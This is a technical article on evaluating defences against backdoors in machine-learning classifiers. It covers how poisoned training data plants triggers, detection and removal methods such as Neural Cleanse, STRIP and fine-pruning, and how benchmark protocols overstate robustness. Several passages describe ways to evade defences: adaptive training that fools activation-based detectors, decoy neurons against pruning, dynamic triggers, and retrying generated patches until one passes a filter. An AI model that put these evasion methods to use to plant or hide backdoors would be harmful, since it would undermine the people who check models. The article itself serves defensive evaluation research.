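# Evaluating Backdoor Defences Against Test-Time Attacks and With Query-Only Access

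## How backdoors work, and what attackers and defenders can see

A backdoor, which some authors call a "trojan", is behaviour that an attacker implants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input carries a trigger, a pattern or transformation chosen by the attacker. The model works as its owner expects on every other input. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture, compute a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, and output the most probable class. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. An owner cannot detect a backdoor by reading through the weights or by testing accuracy on ordinary pictures, which lack the trigger.

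The threat exists because many people use models they did not train, which means a third party has had control of the weights. Training is expensive, so they outsource it to a cloud service, or download trained weights from a public repository and adapt them.

### Poisoning a training set

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the form of the attack that later work usually takes as its baseline. A user sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if their accuracy on a private validation set meets a threshold. The trainer is the attacker. He cannot add a separate trigger detector to the network because the user fixed the design, so the weights have to encode the detector along with the intended task.

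An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. He copies some of the training images, stamps a small patch on each copy, changes its label to a target class of his choice, and trains the network on the mixture in the normal way. After deployment, he stamps the same patch on a new picture, and the network outputs the target class. On the stamped training images, the patch predicts the label better than anything else in the picture, so training fits the weights to it as it would to any useful feature.

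Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger failed to get the attacker's label. They then tested a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. In a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it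 note on it, the sign was classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In another *BadNets* experiment, the attacker relabelled stickered signs at random to cause errors, and the backdoored network's accuracy on such signs fell to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues also showed the stickered signs to the honest network, whose accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. The sticker therefore causes some errors merely by covering part of the sign, and only the rest are due to the backdoor. Running the same attack on a model that never had a backdoor is called a clean-model control, and without one, nobody can tell how much of an attack's success is due to the backdoor.

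### Three numbers

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered:

poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of the training data. A low rate can be enough to plant a backdoor. In a demonstration in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a network trained on 50,000 images, of which 600 (1.2%) were stamped digits, assigned 99.86% of stamped test digits to the target class.

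Clean accuracy measures whether the model still does its job:

clean accuracy = correctly classified ordinary test inputs ÷ all ordinary test inputs

The attack success rate (ASR) measures the backdoor:

ASR = triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered inputs from other classes

Not all papers limit ASR to inputs from other classes. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole test distribution, while *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) restricts it to the non-target classes. This difference can change whether a defence counts as successful.

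For example, a test set might have 10,000 pictures, 1,000 in each of ten classes, with class 7 as the attacker's target. The evaluator sets aside the 1,000 pictures that belong to class 7 and stamps the trigger on the other 9,000. If the model classifies 8,730 of the stamped pictures as class 7, ASR is 8,730 ÷ 9,000 = 97.0%. If a defence reduces that number to 90, ASR falls to 1.0%. If the evaluator stamped all 10,000 pictures instead, and the model still classified the genuine class 7 pictures correctly, ASR would be 9,730 ÷ 10,000 = 97.3% before the defence and 1,090 ÷ 10,000 = 10.9% after it, about eleven times the correct value. Even a perfect defence would have an ASR of 10%, because the 1,000 genuine class 7 pictures would count as successful attacks.

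A low ASR also doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered pictures correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the sum was close to 1 for most pairs of attack and defence. On two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, it was usually lower, so the model still mislabelled some triggered pictures that it no longer assigned to the target class.

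### Perturbations that need no backdoor

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. The attacker typically uses the model's weights to work out which slight changes to a picture's pixels would push it into another class, and repeats the computation for each new picture. The attack works on models that nobody has tampered with, and Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". This is the basic difference from a trigger, which the attacker chooses first and then trains the model to respond to.

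It is tempting to add a second difference, that a trigger works on any picture and a perturbation on only one. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, draw the line partly there. The line does not hold, because universal perturbations exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define one as a single vector v that satisfies two conditions for a classifier k and pictures x from the natural distribution:

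‖v‖ ≤ ξ  and  Pr[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v to ξ. The second requires that adding v change the predicted class of at least a share 1 − δ of images. The search for v goes through 10,000 images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's class, the search adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the result back to the allowed size. In tests on six well-known classifiers, none of them poisoned, one vector per network changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of unseen images. No pixel value moved by more than 10, on a scale where images typically reach about 250.

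A universal perturbation differs from a trigger in its origin, and usually in its aim. The 2016 definition counts any change of label as a success, whereas ASR counts only inputs classified as the target class. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the model mostly assigned perturbed pictures to a few dominant classes, although the method didn't target any class. A fixed pattern that sends many pictures to one class is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until someone has run the same search on a clean model.

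### Neural Cleanse, an offline defence

An offline defence works on data or on a model before use, so it has no limit on response time. One such defence is trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model assign many inputs to one class and treats such a pattern as a sign of a backdoor. The best-known example is Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues based it on the observation that getting a model to classify pictures from every other class as, say, "stop sign" should require large changes to the pictures. If the model has a backdoor for that class, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

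The defence tries each class t in turn as a possible target. For each it looks for two things: a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds colours. Together they turn a picture x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 0 the picture keeps its own colours, and where it is 1 the pattern covers them. Starting from a set of clean pictures, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

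loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered pictures to class t. The second is small when the mask covers little of the picture, because |m| is the sum of the mask's values. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues tune it during the search so that f assigns more than 99% of the clean pictures, once altered, to class t.

That leaves one mask per class, and a search of this kind yields a mask for every class whether or not a backdoor exists. The question is whether one is abnormally small. The defence takes the median mask size, then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median, and computes for each class

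anomaly index = | |m| − median | ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

It flags a class if the index exceeds 2 and the mask is smaller than the median. For example, if the median is 100 and the MAD is 15, a class with a mask of size 40 gets an index of 60 ÷ 22.2 = 2.7 and is flagged as backdoored, while a class with a mask of size 70 gets 1.3 and passes.

The index was above 3 in six backdoored models and below 2 in their clean counterparts. The method was less reliable at identifying which class was infected. On a face recogniser with 1,283 identities, it flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the true target. On German traffic signs, in images 32 pixels wide, the infected class stopped standing out once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that sends inputs to a given class, and the pattern it finds may not be the attacker's. In one model the original trigger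 had a mask size of 3,481, while the search returned one of 311 in another part of the image that also worked.

The search follows gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel and are computed from the model's weights. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the defender has the trained network and a set of correctly labelled samples.

### STRIP, a run-time defence

A run-time defence inspects or alters inputs while the model is in use. STRIP is a run-time defence that doesn't need access to the model's weights. It relies on a strong trigger continuing to work when much of the image around it changes. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 8. When they blend the clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's predictions vary, but when the 8 carries the trigger, the network predicts the target class for every blend.

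For each incoming picture, the defence draws N clean pictures from a held-out set and superimposes each on a copy of the input. It runs all N blends through the model and records the probabilities. Writing p(n,i) for the probability that the model gives class i on blend n, it then computes the average entropy

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ p(n,i) · log₂ p(n,i)

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and 1 when it splits it evenly between two classes. If H falls below a threshold, the defence treats the input as triggered.

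STRIP's formula averages how unsure the model is on each blend. It does not compare predictions across blends, although the method is usually described as checking whether the predicted class stays the same. A model that gave a different answer to every blend, each time with full confidence, would also score 0. In practice, a blend of two ordinary pictures tends to be ambiguous, so the formula and the usual description tend to agree, but the formula needs the model's confidence as well as its predicted classes.

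The defender has no triggered examples, so she measures H on clean pictures, fits a normal curve to the values, and sets the threshold so that a tolerable share of clean pictures falls below it. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean values had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and allowing false alarms on 1% of clean inputs put the threshold at 0.28. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each setting, with N = 100. At the 1% setting, no triggered picture got past the defence on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs. On MNIST with a small square trigger, 1.85% did, although Gao and colleagues state that this setting always keeps the figure under 1%. On the traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

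STRIP and Neural Cleanse both assume that one trigger works on pictures of nearly every class. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective when the trigger works only on certain source classes, a case they place outside their threat model. Wang and colleagues handle this case by running Neural Cleanse's search for every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes; they tried this on one pair of digits. Dynamic triggers, whose form or position varies, often with the input, fit this assumption even less well.

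### Removing a backdoor

Purification changes the model itself. The simplest method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on clean examples. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why it can fail. A backdoor of the BadNets kind tends to occupy neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Training updates only the weights of neurons that at least one example activates, so fine-tuning on clean examples leaves the backdoor in place. Pruning removes those neurons directly. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons by average activity, and deletes them in order, starting with the least active, until accuracy drops too far. Fine-pruning does this first and then fine-tunes. On a recogniser of spoken digits, fine-tuning cut ASR from 77% to 43.5%, while fine-pruning cut it to 2% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.8%. On a traffic-sign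 detector, where any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, ASR was 92.1% after fine-tuning and 28.8% after fine-pruning. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tune on images that carry the pattern recovered by Neural Cleanse but keep their correct labels. On German traffic signs, this cut ASR from 97.4% to 0.14% and clean accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas fine-tuning on clean images alone left ASR at 95.7%. All of these tests applied the original trigger to the purified model.

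### Two meanings of "online"

The literature uses "online" for both attacks and defences. For defences, it refers to when they run. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a defence online if it works during execution, usually under a time limit, and offline if it runs apart from the main process. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) uses the words the same way and observes that defences can inspect inputs at either stage but usually inspect models offline. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also separates offline from online inspection, and lists backdoor removal, with or without a prior check, as another kind of countermeasure.

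Abbasi and colleagues use "online scenarios" differently, to mean attacks in which the adversary supplies the trigger, or a perturbation that the attack needs, only at test time. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses "online" in another sense, for online learning, where a model keeps updating on a stream of new data.

The plainer terms are run-time defence and test-time attack. Every backdoor attack has a step at test time, when somebody presents the trigger, but it counts as a test-time attack only if the attacker chooses or adjusts the input pattern after deployment. Whether a defence is run-time is independent of whether the attack is test-time. STRIP is a run-time defence that was tested mainly against fixed triggers. Neural Cleanse runs before deployment, but a model that passes it may later face a test-time attack.

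### Who has access to what

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are ambiguous unless the writer says whose access they describe. White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal activations. Black-box access usually means query-only access, which is the ability only to submit inputs and see outputs. Both terms apply in the setting that Gao and colleagues assume, where the attacker has full access to the training data and the weights but the defender sees only the model's outputs.

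With query-only access, a query returns either the class probabilities (score feedback) or only the predicted class (label feedback).

| Party | Weights | Training data | Scores | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who trains the model, as in BadNets | Sets them | Adds, alters and relabels | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker who can only slip examples into the data | No | Controls a small share | Only if the service returns them | By querying |
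| User who trains on data from an untrusted source | Yes | Yes, without knowing which examples carry a trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Defender using Neural Cleanse | Yes | Clean labelled samples only | Yes | Yes |
| Defender using fine-pruning | Yes, and changes them | Clean labelled samples only | Yes | Yes |
| Defender using STRIP | No | Clean held-out images only | Yes | Yes |
| Query-only defender, score feedback | No | No | Yes | Yes |
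| Query-only defender, label feedback | No | No | No | Yes |

Clean samples are a separate resource, and defenders nearly always get them. Abad and colleagues give their defender a trusted clean set under every threat model, including black-box, and describe this as standard in the literature.

The table leaves out what an attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge, and can succeed with no extra access to the model. Liu and colleagues built one against pruning. Their attacker trains a clean network, prunes its silent neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the pruned ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes the network removes the decoys first. On a face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23%. But clean inputs now activate the same neurons as the backdoor, so fine-tuning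 can change those neurons and weaken it. On the traffic-sign detector, the adaptive attack had an ASR of 41.9% after fine-tuning, lower than the ordinary attack's 92.1%.

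## How defences are usually tested

Most papers that propose a backdoor defence test it in much the same way. The researchers implant a backdoor with a trigger they know, apply the defence, replay the same trigger on held-out images, and report ASR and clean accuracy before and after. Each step assumes something about the attacker or the defender, and some of these assumptions make defences look stronger than they are.

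### The protocol and its assumptions

Wu and colleagues maintain BackdoorBench, the shared test bed for this procedure. Its 2024 version contains code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main evaluation pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences and varies the dataset, network design and poisoning rate, producing 11,492 results.

The evaluator first chooses an attack and a poisoning rate, then trains the model. This assumes that a real attacker would make similar choices. A higher poisoning rate doesn't always make a harder test. For defences that fine-tune on clean pictures, Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. They explained this using one attack on CIFAR-10. At 5% poisoning, the model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning pictures correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, it classified only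 92% correctly, and the larger correction also disrupted the backdoor. Another defence sets aside 500 training images that it suspects of carrying a trigger. At 10% poisoning all 500 were poisoned, so a paper that tested only that rate would have reported a success, but at 5% all 500 were clean.

The evaluator may also keep only the backdoors that work well. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) examines the effect of this in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran backdoor-detection competitions. One round, on language models, included a poisoned model only if every trigger in it had an ASR above 95%. Four teams' detectors separated these models from clean ones perfectly. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on question-answering models, the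 effect was small. The median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Twelve models is a small sample, and the two rounds gave different results, but a detector's score on strong backdoors can't be assumed to hold for weak ones.

Next, the defender gets her resources. In BackdoorBench, the fine-tuning defences receive clean images equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. This assumes that a real user has such images and the model's weights. The defender then runs the defence, usually with settings that its inventors found by experiment. This assumes that those settings suit a model whose backdoor, if any, she knows nothing about.

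Finally, the evaluator stamps the training trigger on test pictures and counts. This assumes that the attacker will present that trigger and no other. The evaluator must also weigh the fall in ASR against the loss of accuracy, and the choice of formula matters. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

A rise in either quantity counts as a fall of zero. TrojAI used a product instead:

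Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Suppose a ten-class model starts with an ASR of 97% and a clean accuracy of 93%. A good defence that brings these to 1% and 91% scores 0.97 on both DER and Fidelity. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 on DER and 0 on Fidelity. A defence that makes the model give the same non-target answer to every picture brings ASR to 0% and accuracy to 10%. It scores 0.57 on DER, slightly better than doing nothing, and 0.11 on Fidelity. A middling DER can therefore result from a useless defence, so readers need to see the ASR and clean accuracy as well.

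### What 183 papers did

A review published by Abad and colleagues in November 2025 gives a broad picture of how researchers apply this protocol. It covers the 181 backdoor-defence papers that appeared at nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI, between 2018 and 2025. It also includes STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which appeared elsewhere but are among the defences most often used for comparison in other papers. The review otherwise leaves out journals and smaller conferences, and its 2025 figures are incomplete.

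A typical paper in the collection used three datasets, one to three kinds of network, and one to five attacks. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset. Only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint image over the whole picture. Both date from 2017, and none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021.

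The review reports one of its main figures inconsistently. According to its introduction, over 73% of defences "are evaluated on" MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to its conclusion, 73% are evaluated *only* on those two datasets. Most papers used three datasets, so the introduction's weaker claim is safer to quote.

Many papers also omit one of the protocol's two results, ASR and clean accuracy. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Some of these defences only flag suspicious inputs or models, and detection rates suit them better. But for a defence that changes the model, a fall in ASR means little without clean accuracy. Only about 5% of papers reported how long the defence took to run.

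About 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). This count contradicts the review's own introduction, which states that defences are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers". The count is better evidence because Abad and colleagues went through the papers one at a time. Roughly 77 papers still had no such test, and the percentage doesn't measure how strong the attackers were or show at what point they adapted.

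An attacker can adapt to a defence while training the model and still use a fixed trigger. Tan and Shokri (2019) built such an attacker in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, targeting defences that look for a difference between the model's internal activations on clean and on triggered pictures. The attacker trains a second network, a discriminator, to detect that difference, and penalises the main model whenever the discriminator succeeds. The main model thus learns to respond to the trigger while keeping the two sets of activations alike.

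The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on 5% of the training images. The defence called spectral signatures discards training images with outlying activations and retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, it cut ASR to 1.5% against an ordinary attack, but ASR stayed at 97.3% against the adaptive attack. Activation clustering, a similar defence that sorts the activations into two groups, left ASR at 1.9% against the ordinary attack and 96.2% against the adaptive one. The attacker adapted only during training and presented the same white square afterwards. A paper with this test would belong in the 58%, but the test would not measure how well a defence works against an attacker who changes his inputs after deployment.

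Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy their attacks were. Stealth affects the result because an attack can be hard to detect in one place and obvious in another. WaNet, which warps a picture slightly, is hard to see in the pixels but stands out in the model's activations. Adap-Blend, a variant of Blended, is easier to see in the pixels but stands out less in the activations. A defence that inspects activations should therefore detect WaNet more easily than Adap-Blend, and testing it on many attacks that all stand out in the activations would add little.

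### Running the defences again

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences themselves, using public code and default settings. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, with four network designs. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs had no poisoning. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor uses a universal perturbation as its trigger, and Narcissus leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled. There were 2,798 successful runs, not counting those for two detectors, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn. The computation took more than 170 days.

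No defence was effective on all three datasets. On MNIST the best were NAD, which fine-tunes the model under the guidance of a cleaned copy, and PDB, which plants the defender's own backdoor during training to counter the attacker's. Across the three attacks that worked on MNIST, both defences kept clean accuracy at about 92% to 99% and the attack success rate at roughly 10% to 18%.

Even the remaining 10% may not be a surviving backdoor. Without poisoning, working models had an ASR of about 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. These figures are close to one divided by the number of classes, as they would be if the test pictures included the target class. Measured the same way on MNIST, which has ten classes, ASR would be about 10% even without a backdoor.

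The differences between defences were much clearer on the larger datasets. The table gives percentages at 5% poisoning, averaged across attacks and network designs. The first row gives results without a defence, averaged over all poisoning rates for the attacks that worked on each dataset.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
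| None | 74 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| PDB | 22.0 | 62.2 | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| BadExpert | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Spectral signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 97.7 | 15.5 |

NAD and PDB still worked fairly well on average on CIFAR-100, but their results varied by trigger. Both cut ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers confined to part of the picture or added on top of it, while Narcissus was much harder to stop. On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced the model's accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB didn't finish within ten hours.

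Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that both removed the backdoor on ImageNet-1K and kept the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to about 12%, and the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 68.3% as the poisoning rate increased from 0.5% to 20%. BadExpert, which tries to recognise triggered inputs, preserved accuracy on both datasets but failed to stop most attacks.

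ASR means very little once a model has stopped working. NAD's ASR on ImageNet-1K was 50% both with and without poisoning, so it is not evidence of a half-removed backdoor. A model that gives the same answer for every picture has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the target class, and 0% otherwise. The low ASR of I-BAU, which fine-tunes the model against adversarial examples, is similarly uninformative on ImageNet-1K because the model's accuracy was below 2%. Abad and colleagues also scored each defence on how little its ASR varied between datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB varied least, but two of them had badly damaged their ImageNet-1K models and the other had not produced any.

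These results show what a user would get by running published code on a new problem, not the best that each defence could do. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably led them to underestimate several defences. The results also vary by chance. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. Even without a defence, AdvDoor and Narcissus had an ASR below 6% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet-1K, so a low ASR after a defence would not show that the defence worked.

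The five attacks in the re-tests are standard ones, and none targets the defence being tested, although the review's introduction describes the re-tests as including adaptive attacks. The failures in the table therefore occurred under ordinary replay of a known trigger. They are good evidence that results on small datasets don't transfer to larger ones, but they don't show how much worse the defences would do against an attacker who adapts to them.

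### Whose access inflates a result

When a white-box test assumes unrealistic access, it can either overstate or understate a defence's robustness, because giving the defender more access tends to raise measured robustness and giving the attacker more access tends to lower it.

White-box access for the attacker makes a test harder, because an attacker who can see or set the weights can do everything a weaker attacker can, and more. A defence that withstands the best attack available to such an attacker should also withstand attackers who know less. If such an attacker is unrealistic, as critics may fairly argue, then the test understates robustness.

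Giving the attacker more access makes a test harder only if the attack uses that access. A paper can grant its attacker every power in its threat model and then run an attack that needs almost none of them. The BadNets attacker, for example, controls all of training but only poisons the data. Tan and Shokri built an attack that did use control of training, and it defeated defences that had stopped the ordinary attack.

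Giving the defender white-box access makes the test easier. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, and fine-pruning needs to delete neurons. This is reasonable when the user will have the weights, which is the case Reese and colleagues had in mind for TrojAI. But the result overstates how well the defence protects a user who lacks that access. Abad and colleagues describe a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an online service and can't inspect what comes back. She can't run a white-box defence, so the attack success rate that matters to her is the one measured with no defence, rather than the published figure for the defence.

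The same problem affects comparisons between defences. The re-tests let each defence keep its own assumptions about access, so the table compares defenders with different levels of access. Metasift needs the training data before training begins. PDB, Trap and Replace, and spectral signatures need control over training. Somebody who has downloaded a finished model can use only NAD, I-BAU or BadExpert, and none of these produced a working ImageNet-1K classifier with a low ASR; the only defence that succeeded on that dataset needs access she doesn't have.

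Replaying a fixed trigger inflates robustness in another way, by taking away the attacker's freedom at test time. Let τ₀ be the trigger used in training, and let S be the set of patterns that the attacker could present after deployment, including τ₀. The usual test measures ASR(τ₀), but an attacker who can search S achieves

max over τ in S of ASR(τ) ≥ ASR(τ₀)

The replayed figure is therefore a lower bound on what the attacker can do. A high figure means the defence has failed, but a low one means only that it has stopped one pattern. How much can be inferred about the rest of S depends on how the defence works, and any such inference is especially doubtful if the defence trained the model to ignore a pattern resembling τ₀.

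Wu and colleagues give direct evidence that triggers other than the one used in training can activate a backdoor. They note that evaluations commonly assume the same trigger in training and testing. In their own experiments, they varied the test trigger on backdoored models without a defence. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to the patch in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. For Blended and for SIG, which adds a faint wave-like signal to the picture, a trigger stronger than the one used in training tended to raise ASR. An attacker can thus poison the data with a faint, less conspicuous trigger and present a stronger one later, which a replay test would miss. The same concern applies to purified models, since researchers have re-activated some of them with inputs that differ from the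 original trigger.

If the attacker can search freely, a backdoor defence may be judged on a weakness other than backdoors. When S contains every small change to a picture, it includes ordinary adversarial perturbations, which fool even models that never had a backdoor. The maximum could then be close to 100% for any undefended classifier. This justifies limiting S and running the same search on a clean model, but not reducing S to a single pattern.

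Abbasi and colleagues likewise conclude that evaluation must cover dynamic triggers, hybrid attacks, universal perturbations and defenders with query-only access. Their survey of existing attacks establishes that the usual test omits them, but experiments are needed to determine how much each omission matters.

### The case for the common protocol

The usual argument for a shared protocol is that it makes results comparable. Before common benchmarks, researchers tested each new defence against a few attacks of their own choosing, so it was unclear whether a better number came from a better method or an easier test. BackdoorBench largely solves this within a given setting, but it can't guarantee that a ranking will hold across settings. In its own results, most defences have a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet, the benchmark's 200-class dataset, than on the three easier datasets. The benchmark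 is therefore a reliable guide to which of two defences did better against BadNets on CIFAR-10, but a much weaker guide to choosing a defence for another task.

The work and computing time required are a serious argument for leaving out adaptive attacks. One script can replay a trigger against every defence, whereas a good adaptive attack needs a researcher who understands the defence it targets. Even without such attacks, Abad and colleagues used up the full annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. It would be unreasonable to expect a custom attack for each of the thousands of combinations in a large benchmark. But a paper that proposes a single defence needs a custom attack only for that one, and more than half of the papers in the review included one.

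The best argument for testing defences on planted backdoors is that the ground truth is known. An evaluator who planted the backdoor knows which models are poisoned and which inputs should trigger them, and she needs that knowledge to compute ASR. TrojAI took this approach furthest. The US standards institute NIST trained the models and kept the test set on its own servers. Because teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and adjust it to the score, NIST also held back a second set to check for overfitting. Even so, Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the details of each round, and that many were very sensitive to changes in training settings or in the trigger. They also found clean models with accidental weaknesses that behaved like backdoors and set off false alarms. The label "clean" therefore means only that the evaluator planted no backdoor, and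 the model may still respond to some pattern as if it had one.

The evaluator gains all of this knowledge by planting the backdoor and does not need to replay the same trigger afterwards. The evaluator can therefore keep a clean model for comparison and still let the attacker choose what to present to the defended model.

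## Triggers that change from input to input

An attacker can evade a replay test by never using the same trigger twice. Researchers built the first dynamic triggers around 2020 to defeat defences that search for one fixed pattern. Those early attacks varied the trigger during training in the same way as after deployment. More recent attacks train the model on a single trigger and use different ones after deployment.

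### Random patches and generated patches

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) described three schemes, all of which use a small square patch as the trigger.

In the Random Backdoor scheme, the attacker fills a patch with new random pixel values for each poisoned training image and places it at a position drawn from a short list. With one target class, the model learns to output that class for any image with a noisy patch at a listed position. To plant a backdoor for every class, the attacker divides the image into regions, one per class, and the patch's position determines which class the model outputs.

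The Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) replaces the random pixels with the output of a generator, a small neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a patch. The attacker trains it together with the classifier. In each round, he adjusts the classifier to reduce both its error on clean pictures and the gap between its outputs and the target class on pictures stamped with newly generated patches. He adjusts the generator to reduce only that gap, so it learns to produce patches that the classifier recognises easily. The training doesn't reward variety, and on MNIST the patches looked nearly alike until Salem and colleagues added extra randomness to the generator's last layer.

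The conditional version, c-BaN, also gives the generator the target class as an input. The pattern then identifies the target class, so patches for different classes can share positions.

All three schemes had an ASR of about 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. With a backdoor for every class of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.0% to 92.1%, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. On MNIST, however, c-BaN reached full strength only when 30% of the training data carried triggers, or about 10% if the attacker prepared the generator in advance. The attack still worked when the patch had 16 possible positions, but both ASR and clean accuracy dropped significantly when it could go anywhere.

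### Which assumptions the patches break

Neural Cleanse can flag a class only if one small pattern makes the model assign most images to that class and few other classes have such a pattern. It classified all of Salem and colleagues' models as clean on all three datasets, and several had a lower anomaly index than a clean model. ABS, which also reconstructs triggers, found no backdoors on CIFAR-10.

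Salem and colleagues offer two explanations: the triggers had no fixed pattern or position, and every class had a backdoor. Their experiment cannot separate the two, because every model in it had a backdoor for every class. The second explanation looks stronger for Neural Cleanse. By definition, any Random Backdoor patch at a permitted position works on any picture, so a search could still find a small, reusable pattern. But if all ten classes have equally small masks, none of them is an outlier. The variety of triggers may still hamper the search, since Reese and colleagues list several triggers for one class among the cases that trigger inversion handles badly. Testing random patches with a single target class would have helped settle the question.

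STRIP relies on a trigger still working when the defender blends another picture over it. Random pixels alone don't prevent this, so Salem and colleagues trained c-BaN models with half-strength patches, and on MNIST they also moved the patches from the blank corners to the middle, where the digits overlap them. Blending then disrupted the trigger, and the entropy of triggered pictures overlapped with that of clean ones, though only for some target classes.

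If the defence rejects an input, the attacker can also generate a new patch for the same picture and try again. If each patch had an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give him a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A detection rate measured on single attempts does not account for these retries.

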